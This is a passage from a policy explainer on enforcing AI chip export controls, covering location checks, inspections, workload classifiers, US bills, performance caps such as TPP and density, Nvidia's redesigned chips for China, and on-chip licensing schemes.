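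Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to Transformer, IAPS has also estimated that full coverage would take 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The difference probably depends on whether the operator can rent existing servers, as a demonstration on H100s did using Google's cloud. Even the higher estimate is tiny compared with the estimated $14 billion of smuggled chips.

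The chips may need little work. James Petrie, a computing security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, says Nvidia's documents show that its processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS thought that Nvidia could set up a system in as little as six months.

The CSET researchers compared timing with physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software and several ways for a chip to report its position. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

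The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of the two remaining methods and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections never found more chips per dollar than timing. Because this held across so many assumptions, it is fairly strong evidence about relative cost. It is weaker evidence of how many chips timing would catch in practice, because nobody has run the method on a large scale against smugglers who knew about it. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the method has serious limitations and that how much it would deter smuggling is "unknowable".

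Nvidia has begun using something similar. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must use its free Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and uses communication delays and server data to judge whether they are at their authorised sites (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

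This is the largest use of the idea so far, but the requirement covers the customers who are easiest to check. A neocloud has good reason to install the software because it has a building, a reputation and a need for more chips next year, while a shell company that plans to exist for three months has little reason to do so. Nvidia both sells the chips and checks the buyers, and it would lose sales if it checked too strictly, so a regulator would want the results to go to someone else as well.

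Location checks would also require a list of the chips that should reply. Otherwise, nobody would notice if 500 chips never came online. The regulator could use the list to look up who bought the missing chips and ask that buyer, or the reseller that supplied it, where they were. Brass and Aarne think combining a registry with location checks would make large-scale deception impractical for almost everyone except governments.

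### Sending someone to look

An inspector can visit a data centre, open the servers and compare the serial numbers with the register. Checking every chip would take too long at a large site, but a random sample is enough to expose large-scale diversion. Suppose an owner declares 10,000 chips and has secretly moved 1% of them. An inspector who picks 300 from the list at random and asks to see each one has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The sample size needed hardly changes if the site has 100,000 chips, as long as 1% are missing. But if the owner has moved only ten of the 10,000, a sample of 300 would include none of the missing chips about three times in four.

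The calculation assumes that the owner cannot bring chips back for the inspection. With a week's warning, a company with several sites could move servers from one to fill the racks at another. Short notice solves this problem. Relabelled chips might also pass if the inspector read only the labels, but requiring each chip to sign a cryptographic challenge largely solves that.

Staffing is the main constraint. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) describes BIS as underfunded and dependent on outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar thinks would not be enough. She suggests that exporters or independent auditors do more of the checking, although the United States does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

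A video call would be cheaper than a visit. An auditor could direct an employee around the building with a camera and choose which racks to open, but the owner could stage the scene or generate the video with AI. Avellar would therefore run timing checks all the time and send a person, or ask for a video, only when something looked wrong. That seems the best use of scarce inspectors, since the two methods fail in different ways. A smuggler who had copied a chip's key could pass the timing check, but an inspector who visited would find the rack empty.

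### Working out what the chips are doing

None of these methods shows what a chip is being used for. This is the main argument against tracking in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. A chip in a Singapore server might be running ordinary services for an American company or be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties, and its location would be the same. The objection matters little for a system meant to catch smuggling, but it is serious for anyone who wants to enforce a limit on training, as the stricter proposals do.

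Electricity use is the crudest clue to where AI chips are. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. A site of that size is hard to hide, but a thermal image cannot distinguish AI chips from ordinary cloud servers or cryptocurrency machines, or smuggled chips from legal ones. The method also fails for small groups of chips. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites draw about 20 kilowatts with their servers, roughly as much as two or three home chargers for electric cars.

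Power meters inside the building would reveal more about what the chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use tends to rise and fall in step. When the same chips answer users' questions, their power use follows users' activity over the day. An owner who wanted to hide a training run could obscure its pattern by giving idle chips pointless work, though this would use some extra electricity and slow the run somewhat.

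Cloud companies have better records. They track who rents which chips and for how long for billing, and they can measure traffic between chips without reading the customer's code. The rental records are enough to calculate the largest training run a customer could have done. A customer who rents 5,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the European threshold for systemic risk. At 40% of top speed, which is realistic for a large run, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. The records can therefore rule out a very large run but often cannot confirm one near the threshold.

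Since a model can now be trained across distant sites, a customer could also split the work between two cloud companies, and neither would see all of it. To catch this, a regulator would have to combine several companies' records and know which customers had the same owner. Avellar recommends software that searches company filings for hidden owners, and suggests comparing a customer's stated purpose with its known business. For example, a furniture importer that rents 2,000 chips to "improve its website" would warrant further inquiry. These checks cost little, but they mainly catch customers with poor cover stories.

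Workload classifiers are programs that learn to recognise types of computing job from measurements such as power use, memory activity and network traffic. In one test, a classifier identified jobs correctly about 95% of the time. However, nobody in that test had a reason to disguise a job, and the researchers did not test the classifier against attempts at evasion.

Even without evasion, most alarms from a 95% accurate classifier would be false if forbidden training runs were rare. If a cloud company ran 10,000 large jobs in a year and ten were forbidden training runs, a classifier that was right 95% of the time on both kinds of job would catch nine or ten of the forbidden runs but also flag about 500 permitted ones. Only about one alarm in fifty would be real. An inspector could use the alarms to decide where to look first, but a law that automatically slowed or stopped every flagged job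 would mostly punish legitimate users.

Someone trying to avoid detection would make the figures worse. A developer could mix training with other work, change the rhythm of communication between chips or break a run into pieces that looked like routine fine-tuning. Each trick wastes some computing power, but nobody has measured how much. If hiding a run doubled the computing power it needed, a classifier would be valuable even if it caught nobody, but a serious developer would accept an increase of 5%. Until someone measures this, a treaty that depended on workload classifiers would rely on a result from people who had no reason to cheat.

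### The Chip Security Act

Congress has concentrated on checking where chips are, which is easier than checking what they do. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster backed a matching bill in the House. Supporters have since tried to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

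The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of that bill on 8 December 2026. According to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), published the same day, the bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The bill was not yet law on that date, but the House could vote on it that week.

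The most detailed public version of the tracking plan before then was the one Huizenga offered as an amendment in June. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gave the Commerce Department a choice of methods, which could vary by region and by company:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- regular statements by an American-based company, one of its subsidiaries or another trusted organisation that it still controls all its chips;
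- timing checks through a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country.

The second option would suit large American cloud companies, which already guard their buildings closely and would rather not admit inspectors. But it has some of the weakness of self-reporting, although the company would have to convince Commerce that it kept continuous control of the chips, including during repair and disposal.

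The June deadlines ran from the day the bill became law.

| Deadline | What Commerce would do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Tell Congress which methods it planned to require |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations |
| One year | Issue the final rule and start requiring a method for exported chips |
| Two years, then yearly for three years | Assess whether stronger methods were needed |
| Up to two years after an assessment | Require stronger methods, if it chose to |

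The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to require the first checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that under the version a House committee passed in March, stronger methods might not arrive until four years after enactment. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects to calling the inspections "periodic", because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make some of their visits at random for this reason. The objection is sound, but Commerce could meet it by requiring short-notice visits in its regulations, since nothing in the June wording prevents them.

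A less obvious change, to the reporting duty, may matter more. In March the bill required the final rule to make companies tell BIS whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries. Under the June version, the rule only "may include" that duty. If Commerce left it out, a company could run its checks as required, find that 300 chips had stopped responding, and have no duty under this rule to tell anyone.

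Chipmakers oppose the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they had never put it in writing. His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which drew on an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Two weeks later, however, the company announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement, so it can hardly argue that measuring communication delays is infeasible, though "untested" is still fair if it means untested against smugglers.

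The industry also worries that foreign customers will distrust chips that report their location and buy from Huawei instead. Beijing has already denounced the American chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). The June amendment made several concessions to this concern. It did not direct Commerce to require hardware changes or a mechanism that would shut down a chip in the wrong place, as relocation locks do on some machine tools. Commerce could also waive the requirements on 30 days' notice to Congress if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

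The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that backs the bill, has also tried to reassure customers about privacy. It argued that companies would hold the location data and would contact the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That description fits the June version less well, because it would have let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip exported, with its location and current user, and require anyone in the supply chain to supply the information. This would amount to a registry of American chips abroad, and Rehman wants Congress to make it compulsory because a future treaty could use it. Chips inside the United States would be exempt from all of these requirements, and a chip already abroad would be covered only if someone moved it to another country or transferred it to a new holder.

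## How a performance cap is defined

Location checks help enforce a rule about where chips may go, but the rule must first define which chips are too powerful to go there. Since October 2022, the United States has defined that limit in four ways. Nvidia responded to the first two by designing chips that fell just below the limit. Chinese companies then trained and ran well-known models on those chips and published some of the details, so there is fairly good evidence of the effects of each kind of cap.

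### What a rule can limit

A chip has several speeds, and different AI tasks depend on different ones. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) called for an assessment of Chinese AI chips on about ten measures, including processing power, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, power efficiency and silicon area. A legal cap has to be simpler, because an exporter must be able to tell from a datasheet whether a sale is allowed.

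| Quantity limited | Work it slows most | Work it slows least |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | Training; reading long documents; answering many users at once | Writing an answer for one user |
| Performance density (speed per unit of silicon) | Nothing directly; it stops sellers from splitting a fast chip into small ones | |
| Memory bandwidth | Writing answers, especially long ones | Training on large batches of text |
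| Interconnect bandwidth | Training on many chips; running models too large for one chip | Running a model that fits on one chip |
| Number of chips | All large jobs | Small jobs |
| Total operations | Training runs above the limit | Running a finished model |

Training depends mainly on arithmetic because a chip can load part of a model from memory once and apply it to thousands of pieces of text. But when a language model writes an answer, it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips have to read the model from memory again for each token.

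Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and each takes up 8 bits, for a total of 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second from memory, so it needs about 21 milliseconds to read the model for each token. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so a cap that made it ten times slower would barely affect the speed of a chip serving a single user.

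Companies save money by answering many users together, because each time the chip reads the model from memory, that reading serves all of them. Each extra user adds arithmetic, which eventually takes longer than the reading. A cap on arithmetic speed therefore makes a popular service more expensive to run, even if answers appear as quickly as before.

Interconnect bandwidth matters when a job needs more than one chip, because slow connections leave chips waiting for one another's results. Engineers can shorten the wait with software that lets chips calculate while data is still travelling, so a cap on bandwidth is easier to work around than a cap on arithmetic speed.

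### The two formulas

The United States began limiting computer exports by speed during the Cold War, and total processing performance (TPP) has been the main measure in its export law since October 2023.

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions × bit length

The TPP formula includes a factor of 2 because each multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value that any of them gives. According to Nvidia's datasheet, the fastest H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

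Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only silicon with the three-dimensional transistors that advanced factories make. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,800 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

BIS added a density limit to stop sellers from dividing a banned chip into permitted ones. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into eight small chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,980, well below a limit of 4,800, and a buyer could put all eight in one server. But a density limit would still apply to all eight, because each chip's area would shrink in proportion to its TPP, leaving its density at 19.4.

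The same arithmetic for Nvidia's other chips gives the figures below. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, published the H20's specifications in November 2023. The area of the B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, is an outside estimate.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Interconnect bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 600 |
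| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 900 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

Neither formula accounts for memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, although it has much faster memory and runs large models noticeably faster. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but reads memory faster.

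### October 2022: slower connections

The first rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip until the H100 replaced it, scored 4,992 on the first measure and exactly 600 on the second.

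The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met both the arithmetic speed and interconnect bandwidth conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the restriction by reducing bandwidth alone. In November 2022, it announced the A800, an A100 with its interconnect bandwidth cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's full arithmetic speed for AI work but an interconnect bandwidth of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Chinese companies could legally buy both chips until BIS changed the rule in October 2023.

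One buyer was DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024). The main training stage took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on that cluster, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this came to $5.6 million, which newspapers widely quoted as the cost of the model. The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out what DeepSeek paid for the chips.

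DeepSeek's engineers put a lot of work into working around the slow connections. They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, to manage communication instead of doing the model's arithmetic. They also built the model so that each token needed data from no more than four servers, and scheduled most communication to happen during calculation.

The published figures allow a rough check on how well this worked. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the main stage needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by the chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each H800, or 35% of its top speed at 16 bits. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on uncapped H100s. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in faster 8-bit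 numbers, which raises its percentage, but V3's design also requires more communication between chips than Llama's, which lowers it. The cap probably slowed training somewhat and required a good deal of extra engineering, but DeepSeek still trained a model close to the best American ones of the day.

DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, on V3. It later reported that the additional reasoning training used 512 H800s for about twelve days in total.

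DeepSeek's experience training V3 on H800s is strong evidence that a cap on interconnect bandwidth alone fails, at least for a cluster of 2,000 chips. People often cite it as proof that performance caps fail in general, but the H800's arithmetic was uncapped, so V3 shows little about what a limit on TPP would have done.

### October 2023: slower arithmetic

BIS dropped the interconnect test and replaced it with TPP and performance density. The new rule had two tiers for data-centre chips.

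| TPP | Performance density | To sell to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, normally refused |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Seller must notify BIS first |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Seller must notify BIS first |

BIS evidently used the A100 as its reference point, since the A100 only slightly exceeds both upper limits. The H800's performance was more than three times both limits, so its sales stopped.

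Nvidia had three new chips ready within weeks. According to SemiAnalysis, each fell just short of a different line:

- The H20 had a TPP of 2,368, just 1.3% below 2,400. Its density of 2.9 was under 3.2, so the last row did not apply either.
- The L20 had a TPP of about 1,910, so it had to keep its density below 3.2. It came in at 3.1.
- The L2 had a density of about 5.2, which would have required notification at a TPP of 1,600. Its TPP was about 1,540.

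Nvidia did the same with its gaming cards. The rule covered consumer chips only if their TPP was 4,800 or more. The RTX 4090 had a TPP of about 5,300, and Nvidia's version for China, the RTX 4090 D, had about 4,700.

The H20 used the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with most of its arithmetic capacity unavailable. That was wasteful, but it helped Nvidia meet the density limit, because unused circuits still count toward the chip's area. BIS then had no limit on memory or interconnect bandwidth, so Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 and restored the full 900 gigabytes per second between chips.

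This made the H20 a poor chip for training but a good one for running models. It can read the whole 70-billion-parameter model described above in 17.5 milliseconds, compared with 21 for the H100, so a single user would get about 57 tokens per second instead of 48. But the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users, compared with nearly 300 for the H100, and at full load the H100 produces almost seven times as many tokens. Real services fall between these extremes because the chip also has to read each user's conversation from memory, and the H20 compares better when conversations are long.

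The distinction between training and running models also became less useful for setting policy. Developers now teach models to reason partly by having them write many long answers and rewarding the good ones. Writing those answers takes the same kind of computation as serving users, so a chip with fast memory can do a large share of this kind of training.

### The H20's ban and return

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip to fit the rules, "I'm going to control it the very next day", but the H20, one such chip, stayed legal for another 16 months.

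On 9 April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors in a filing that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them. The *Financial Times* reported that Intel had told its Chinese customers the thresholds: 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth, 1,100 for interconnect bandwidth, or 1,700 for the two combined. The H20's memory bandwidth was almost three times the memory threshold. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion, mostly for H20s it could no longer sell.

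This was the first US limit on AI chips that dealt directly with running models. BIS imposed it by letter, which was quicker than publishing a general rule but left other companies to learn the thresholds from the press.

The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. By then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October. The technical case for restricting the H20 did not change between April and July, so the reversal is evidence about American trade policy, not about whether the cap worked.

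### The terms for selling H200s

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the American government, according to a legal alert on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect the next month with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which allows officials to consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, at 15,800 and 4,800, while Blackwell chips exceed both. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS apparently set the TPP limit to include it.

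The TPP limit for a possible licence was now more than four times the 4,800 at which BIS had previously refused nearly every application. BIS added conditions that its earlier rules had lacked:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This prevents Nvidia from designing a chip specially for China to fit the new limits.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
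- The seller must state the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power use, and explain any change since its launch.
- The chips must pass through an American laboratory, which may test a sample of each batch instead of every chip.

The 50% condition limits the number of chips as well as their speed. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that it would allow just under a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. A million H200s have about the same total arithmetic speed as 6.7 million H20s. A quota based on American sales also has the odd effect of letting Nvidia sell more of an ageing chip to China the more it sells at home.

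The administration made two main arguments. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The administration also argued that the chips were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The H200 is well behind Blackwell, but for a Chinese buyer the relevant comparison is with the chips it could otherwise get. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach seventeen times by 2027. An American chip that is out of date in the United States can therefore still be the best one available in China.

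Kessler's argument depends on Chinese developers coming to rely on American chips, and Beijing can prevent that. Tang and Tran describe reports that Chinese regulators approved some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of domestic chips, and warned companies against foreign chips unless strictly necessary. Tang and Tran expect the H200 to help China train better models in the short term without slowing its effort to replace American hardware.

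### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress responded with the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would take part of the decision away from BIS by treating exports of advanced chips to China somewhat like arms sales, which Congress can block. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Lawfare. That version would have banned Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

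The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) creates two classes of data-centre chip, and its numbers combine most of the earlier rules. Senator Jim Banks introduced this Senate version in April with five co-sponsors from both parties.

| Class | A chip belongs to it if it has | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | TPP of 4,800; or 2,400 with a density of 1.6; or 1,600 with a density of 3.2; or memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s, interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s, or 1,700 GB/s for both together | Licence possible, after at least 30 days' notice to Congress |
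| Restricted, any age | TPP of 21,000; or 1,600 with a density of 21 | Always refused |
| Restricted, first marketed after 1 January 2026 | TPP of 4,800; or 2,400 with a density of 1.6; or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | Always refused |

All the figures are minimums. None of the arithmetic limits in the table covers the H20, and none did in 2023, but its memory bandwidth makes it a covered chip. The H200 is also covered, but it is not in the restricted class because its density of 19.4 is slightly below 21 and it went on sale before 2026. The B200's TPP alone makes it restricted. Half a B200 would have a TPP of 18,000, but its density would still be about 22 based on the estimated area, so it would also be restricted.

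The date in the last row is the bill's most useful defence against chips designed to fit just under its limits. Without it, Nvidia could develop a chip for China with a TPP of 20,900 and a density of 20. Because of the date, the bill bans any new chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, though the H200, with more than three times that TPP, could still get a licence. The exception covers only older chips, so designers can't build new ones to qualify for it. The bill would still not ban a new chip with the H20's arithmetic performance and far faster memory. Such a chip would be covered but not restricted, so its sale would depend on BIS and Congress.

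The Senate version would also have cancelled existing licences and refused new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. BIS could not have changed the thresholds until two years after that. Setting thresholds in law makes it harder for companies to lobby for looser ones, but it also slows the response to unexpected chip designs.

A later version is in the negotiated defence bill of December 2026. Chris McGuire, a White House security official under Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. It would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and require Commerce to license remote access to them. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the package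 within days. The year before, Nvidia led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

If the bill became law in December 2026, an 18-month ban would run until mid-2028, when the first Blackwell chips will be more than three years old. The United States would then have to decide whether to allow sales of the B200, as it did with the H200, which was nearly two years old when Trump approved its sale.

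### Chips made to fit, and what they cost their users

Critics of performance caps can point to at least six Nvidia products that fell just below a threshold. A company with thousands of engineers can redesign a chip in months, while BIS took a year to close the gap that allowed sales of the A800 and H800, and 18 months to restrict the H20. Chips sold in the meantime stay in use. DeepSeek published V3, which it trained on H800s, more than a year after BIS stopped H800 sales.

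Defenders reply that a cap is supposed to make chipmakers design down to the limit. They compare it to a speed limit of 100 kilometres per hour, which has not failed if most drivers do 98. On this view, a cap should be judged by how much worse off the buyer is with the permitted chip than with one above the cap.

The H800's performance limits did not hinder training very much, but the H20's would have. DeepSeek's main training stage took 54 days on 2,048 H800s. On the same number of H20s, it would have taken about a year, assuming the chips reached the same share of their top speed. Finishing in 54 days would have required about 13,700 H20s. At the $12,000 to $15,000 per chip that Reuters reported in early 2024, these would have cost at least $164 million, compared with about $61 million for 2,048 H800s at $30,000 each. The H20s would also have used nearly four times as much electricity in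 total, even though each draws up to 400 watts, compared with 700 for an H800.

A large technology company could afford an extra $100 million, but the penalty grows with the size of the cluster. To match the 100,000 H100s that xAI switched on in 2024, a Chinese rival would have needed about 670,000 H20s. The H20s would have cost at least $8 billion instead of $3 billion and drawn about 270 megawatts instead of 70, not counting servers and the extra networking. Combining so many chips is also hard. A cap on arithmetic performance therefore most burdens the largest training runs, which are the ones that advocates of compute limits worry about.

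The penalty was much smaller for running models. In the example with one user, the H20 was faster than the H100, and Nvidia charged less than half as much for it. A Chinese company offering a reasoning model to customers might well have chosen H20s even if H100s had been legal. Many Chinese companies bought H20s, although Huawei's Ascend 910B had about twice the rated arithmetic speed. Until April 2025, the American cap therefore did little to slow the use of AI in China.

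Whether that counts as a failure depends on the cap's purpose. Tang and Tran complain that American policy has never settled whether it aims to put a ceiling on China's AI capability, slow its growth or merely influence the conditions in which it develops. Limiting TPP and density is a reasonable way to slow frontier training. A government that also wants to limit how many AI agents a rival can run needs to limit memory bandwidth or the number of chips.

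Which quantities a cap limits has mattered more than the exact thresholds. Nvidia evaded the 2022 rule by cutting the feature that DeepSeek's engineers could most easily do without, and the 2023 rule left it free to improve the H20's memory. A rule that limits arithmetic, memory and connections together gives designers less room to trade one for another, but it would also cover more chips that nobody considers dangerous. A gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has a memory bandwidth of about 1,800 gigabytes per second, over the Senate bill's limit of 1,400. The bill exempts it only because Nvidia does not design or market it for data centres.

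## Building a cap into a chip

The export limits apply at the moment of sale. Nvidia meets them in the factory, which fixes the chip's top speed for the rest of its working life. That works for a rule about which chips may go to China, but Buterin's emergency brake, which would limit chips only in a crisis, would need a limit that someone can change after the sale. So would a treaty that let approved owners run chips at full speed and stopped everyone else. Engineers have designed several adjustable limits, though almost all of them exist only on paper or in simulation.

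### Limits set before sale

Nvidia makes its slower chips largely by switching off parts of faster ones. An H100 has 132 working cores, the blocks of circuitry that do the arithmetic. The H20 uses the same silicon design but has only 78. With fewer cores alone, the H20 would have about 59% of the H100's speed. It is rated at 15% of that speed, so each remaining core must also do AI arithmetic at roughly a quarter of the rate of an H100 core.

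Chipmakers were disabling cores long before export controls became a reason to do so. A large chip often has a few defects, but the maker can still sell it by turning off the faulty cores. The full H100 design has 144 cores, and even the fastest H100 on sale has twelve of them switched off.

The usual tool is a fuse, a tiny link in the silicon that the factory burns out with a pulse of current. The chip reads its fuses whenever it starts and leaves off any cores that the burnt fuses mark as disabled. An owner can't restore a burnt fuse without altering the silicon. A limit set in firmware can be much easier to reverse. AMD launched its Radeon HD 6950 graphics card in December 2010, and within weeks owners had loaded firmware from the more expensive 6970 and turned on the disabled cores.

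| Limit | How a maker can set it | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cores | Fuses or firmware | Fuses are practically permanent; different firmware could restore the cores |
| Lower clock speed (fewer steps per second) | A ceiling in firmware | The maker can raise it with an update; an owner would need altered firmware or changes to the circuit board |
| Fewer links to other chips | Fuses, firmware or missing wiring | Missing wiring needs new packaging; a firmware limit needs only new firmware |
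| Lower power limit | Firmware | Easy for the maker to change in either direction |

The A800 shows how coarse a limit on links can be. An A100 has twelve links of 50 gigabytes per second each, so the A800's 400 gigabytes per second equals the capacity of eight links.

A permanent limit is hard for the chip's owner to remove, but the regulator can't adjust it either. When BIS decided that the H20 was too fast, it could stop further sales but could not slow the H20s already in China. A firmware limit can be raised or lowered, so its strength depends on who controls the firmware. Recent AI chips such as the H100 run only firmware that carries the maker's cryptographic signature. This check, called secure boot, would block the trick that worked on the 2010 graphics card.

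### A permit that runs out

Offline licensing makes a chip's speed depend on a digital permit. A regulator issues a licence for a set amount of work, and a meter on the chip counts the work done. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops. The owner can load the next licence from a memory stick, so the scheme also works in data centres with no internet connection. O'Gara and colleagues point to a similar commercial product, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip.

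Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed the simplest version that a chipmaker could deliver quickly. Its meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. An A100 completes 1.41 billion of them per second, so a licence for 10¹⁵ cycles, the figure in Petrie's example, lasts about eight days. For a university with one A100, a full cycle would go like this:

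1. The university reads the chip's identity number and sends it to the regulator, by email if necessary.
2. The regulator writes a small file containing that identity number, the allowance of 10¹⁵ cycles and a licence number higher than any it has issued for the chip before. It signs the file with its secret key.
3. The chip starts up and confirms that its firmware is genuine. It then checks that the regulator's signature is valid, that the identity number is its own, that it has never used this licence number or a higher one, and that the allowance is a sensible figure.
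4. The chip permanently records the licence number, adds 10¹⁵ cycles to its allowance and runs normally.
5. The allowance falls with every cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The identity number stops the university from using one licence on a thousand chips, and the licence number stops it from using the same licence twice. If the next licence is already in the chip's memory, work continues with hardly a pause. A company with 100,000 such chips would use about 12,000 licences a day, but software could handle nearly all the applications.

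Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can already track them and they closely approximate time. This keeps the design simple, but a licensed chip runs at full speed and uses up its allowance at the same rate whatever the job. The regulator can decide who may use a chip and for how long, but would need other evidence to decide what it may be used for.

Petrie's chip stops completely without a licence. A 2024 design from the research organisation RAND, reported by Ansari, would instead slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. An H100 at 1% would have a TPP of about 158, a tenth of the lowest limit in the 2023 export rules. The owner could still save unfinished work and test the machine. But 100,000 unlicensed H100s at 1% could together do as much arithmetic as 1,000 licensed ones, enough to reach the European threshold in about four months at top speed. Linking that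 many slow chips would be very inefficient, so the real danger is smaller. A regulator worried about the largest owners would still want a floor below 1%.

### What a chip needs before it can check a licence

Petrie rates two kinds of hardware security as highly important:

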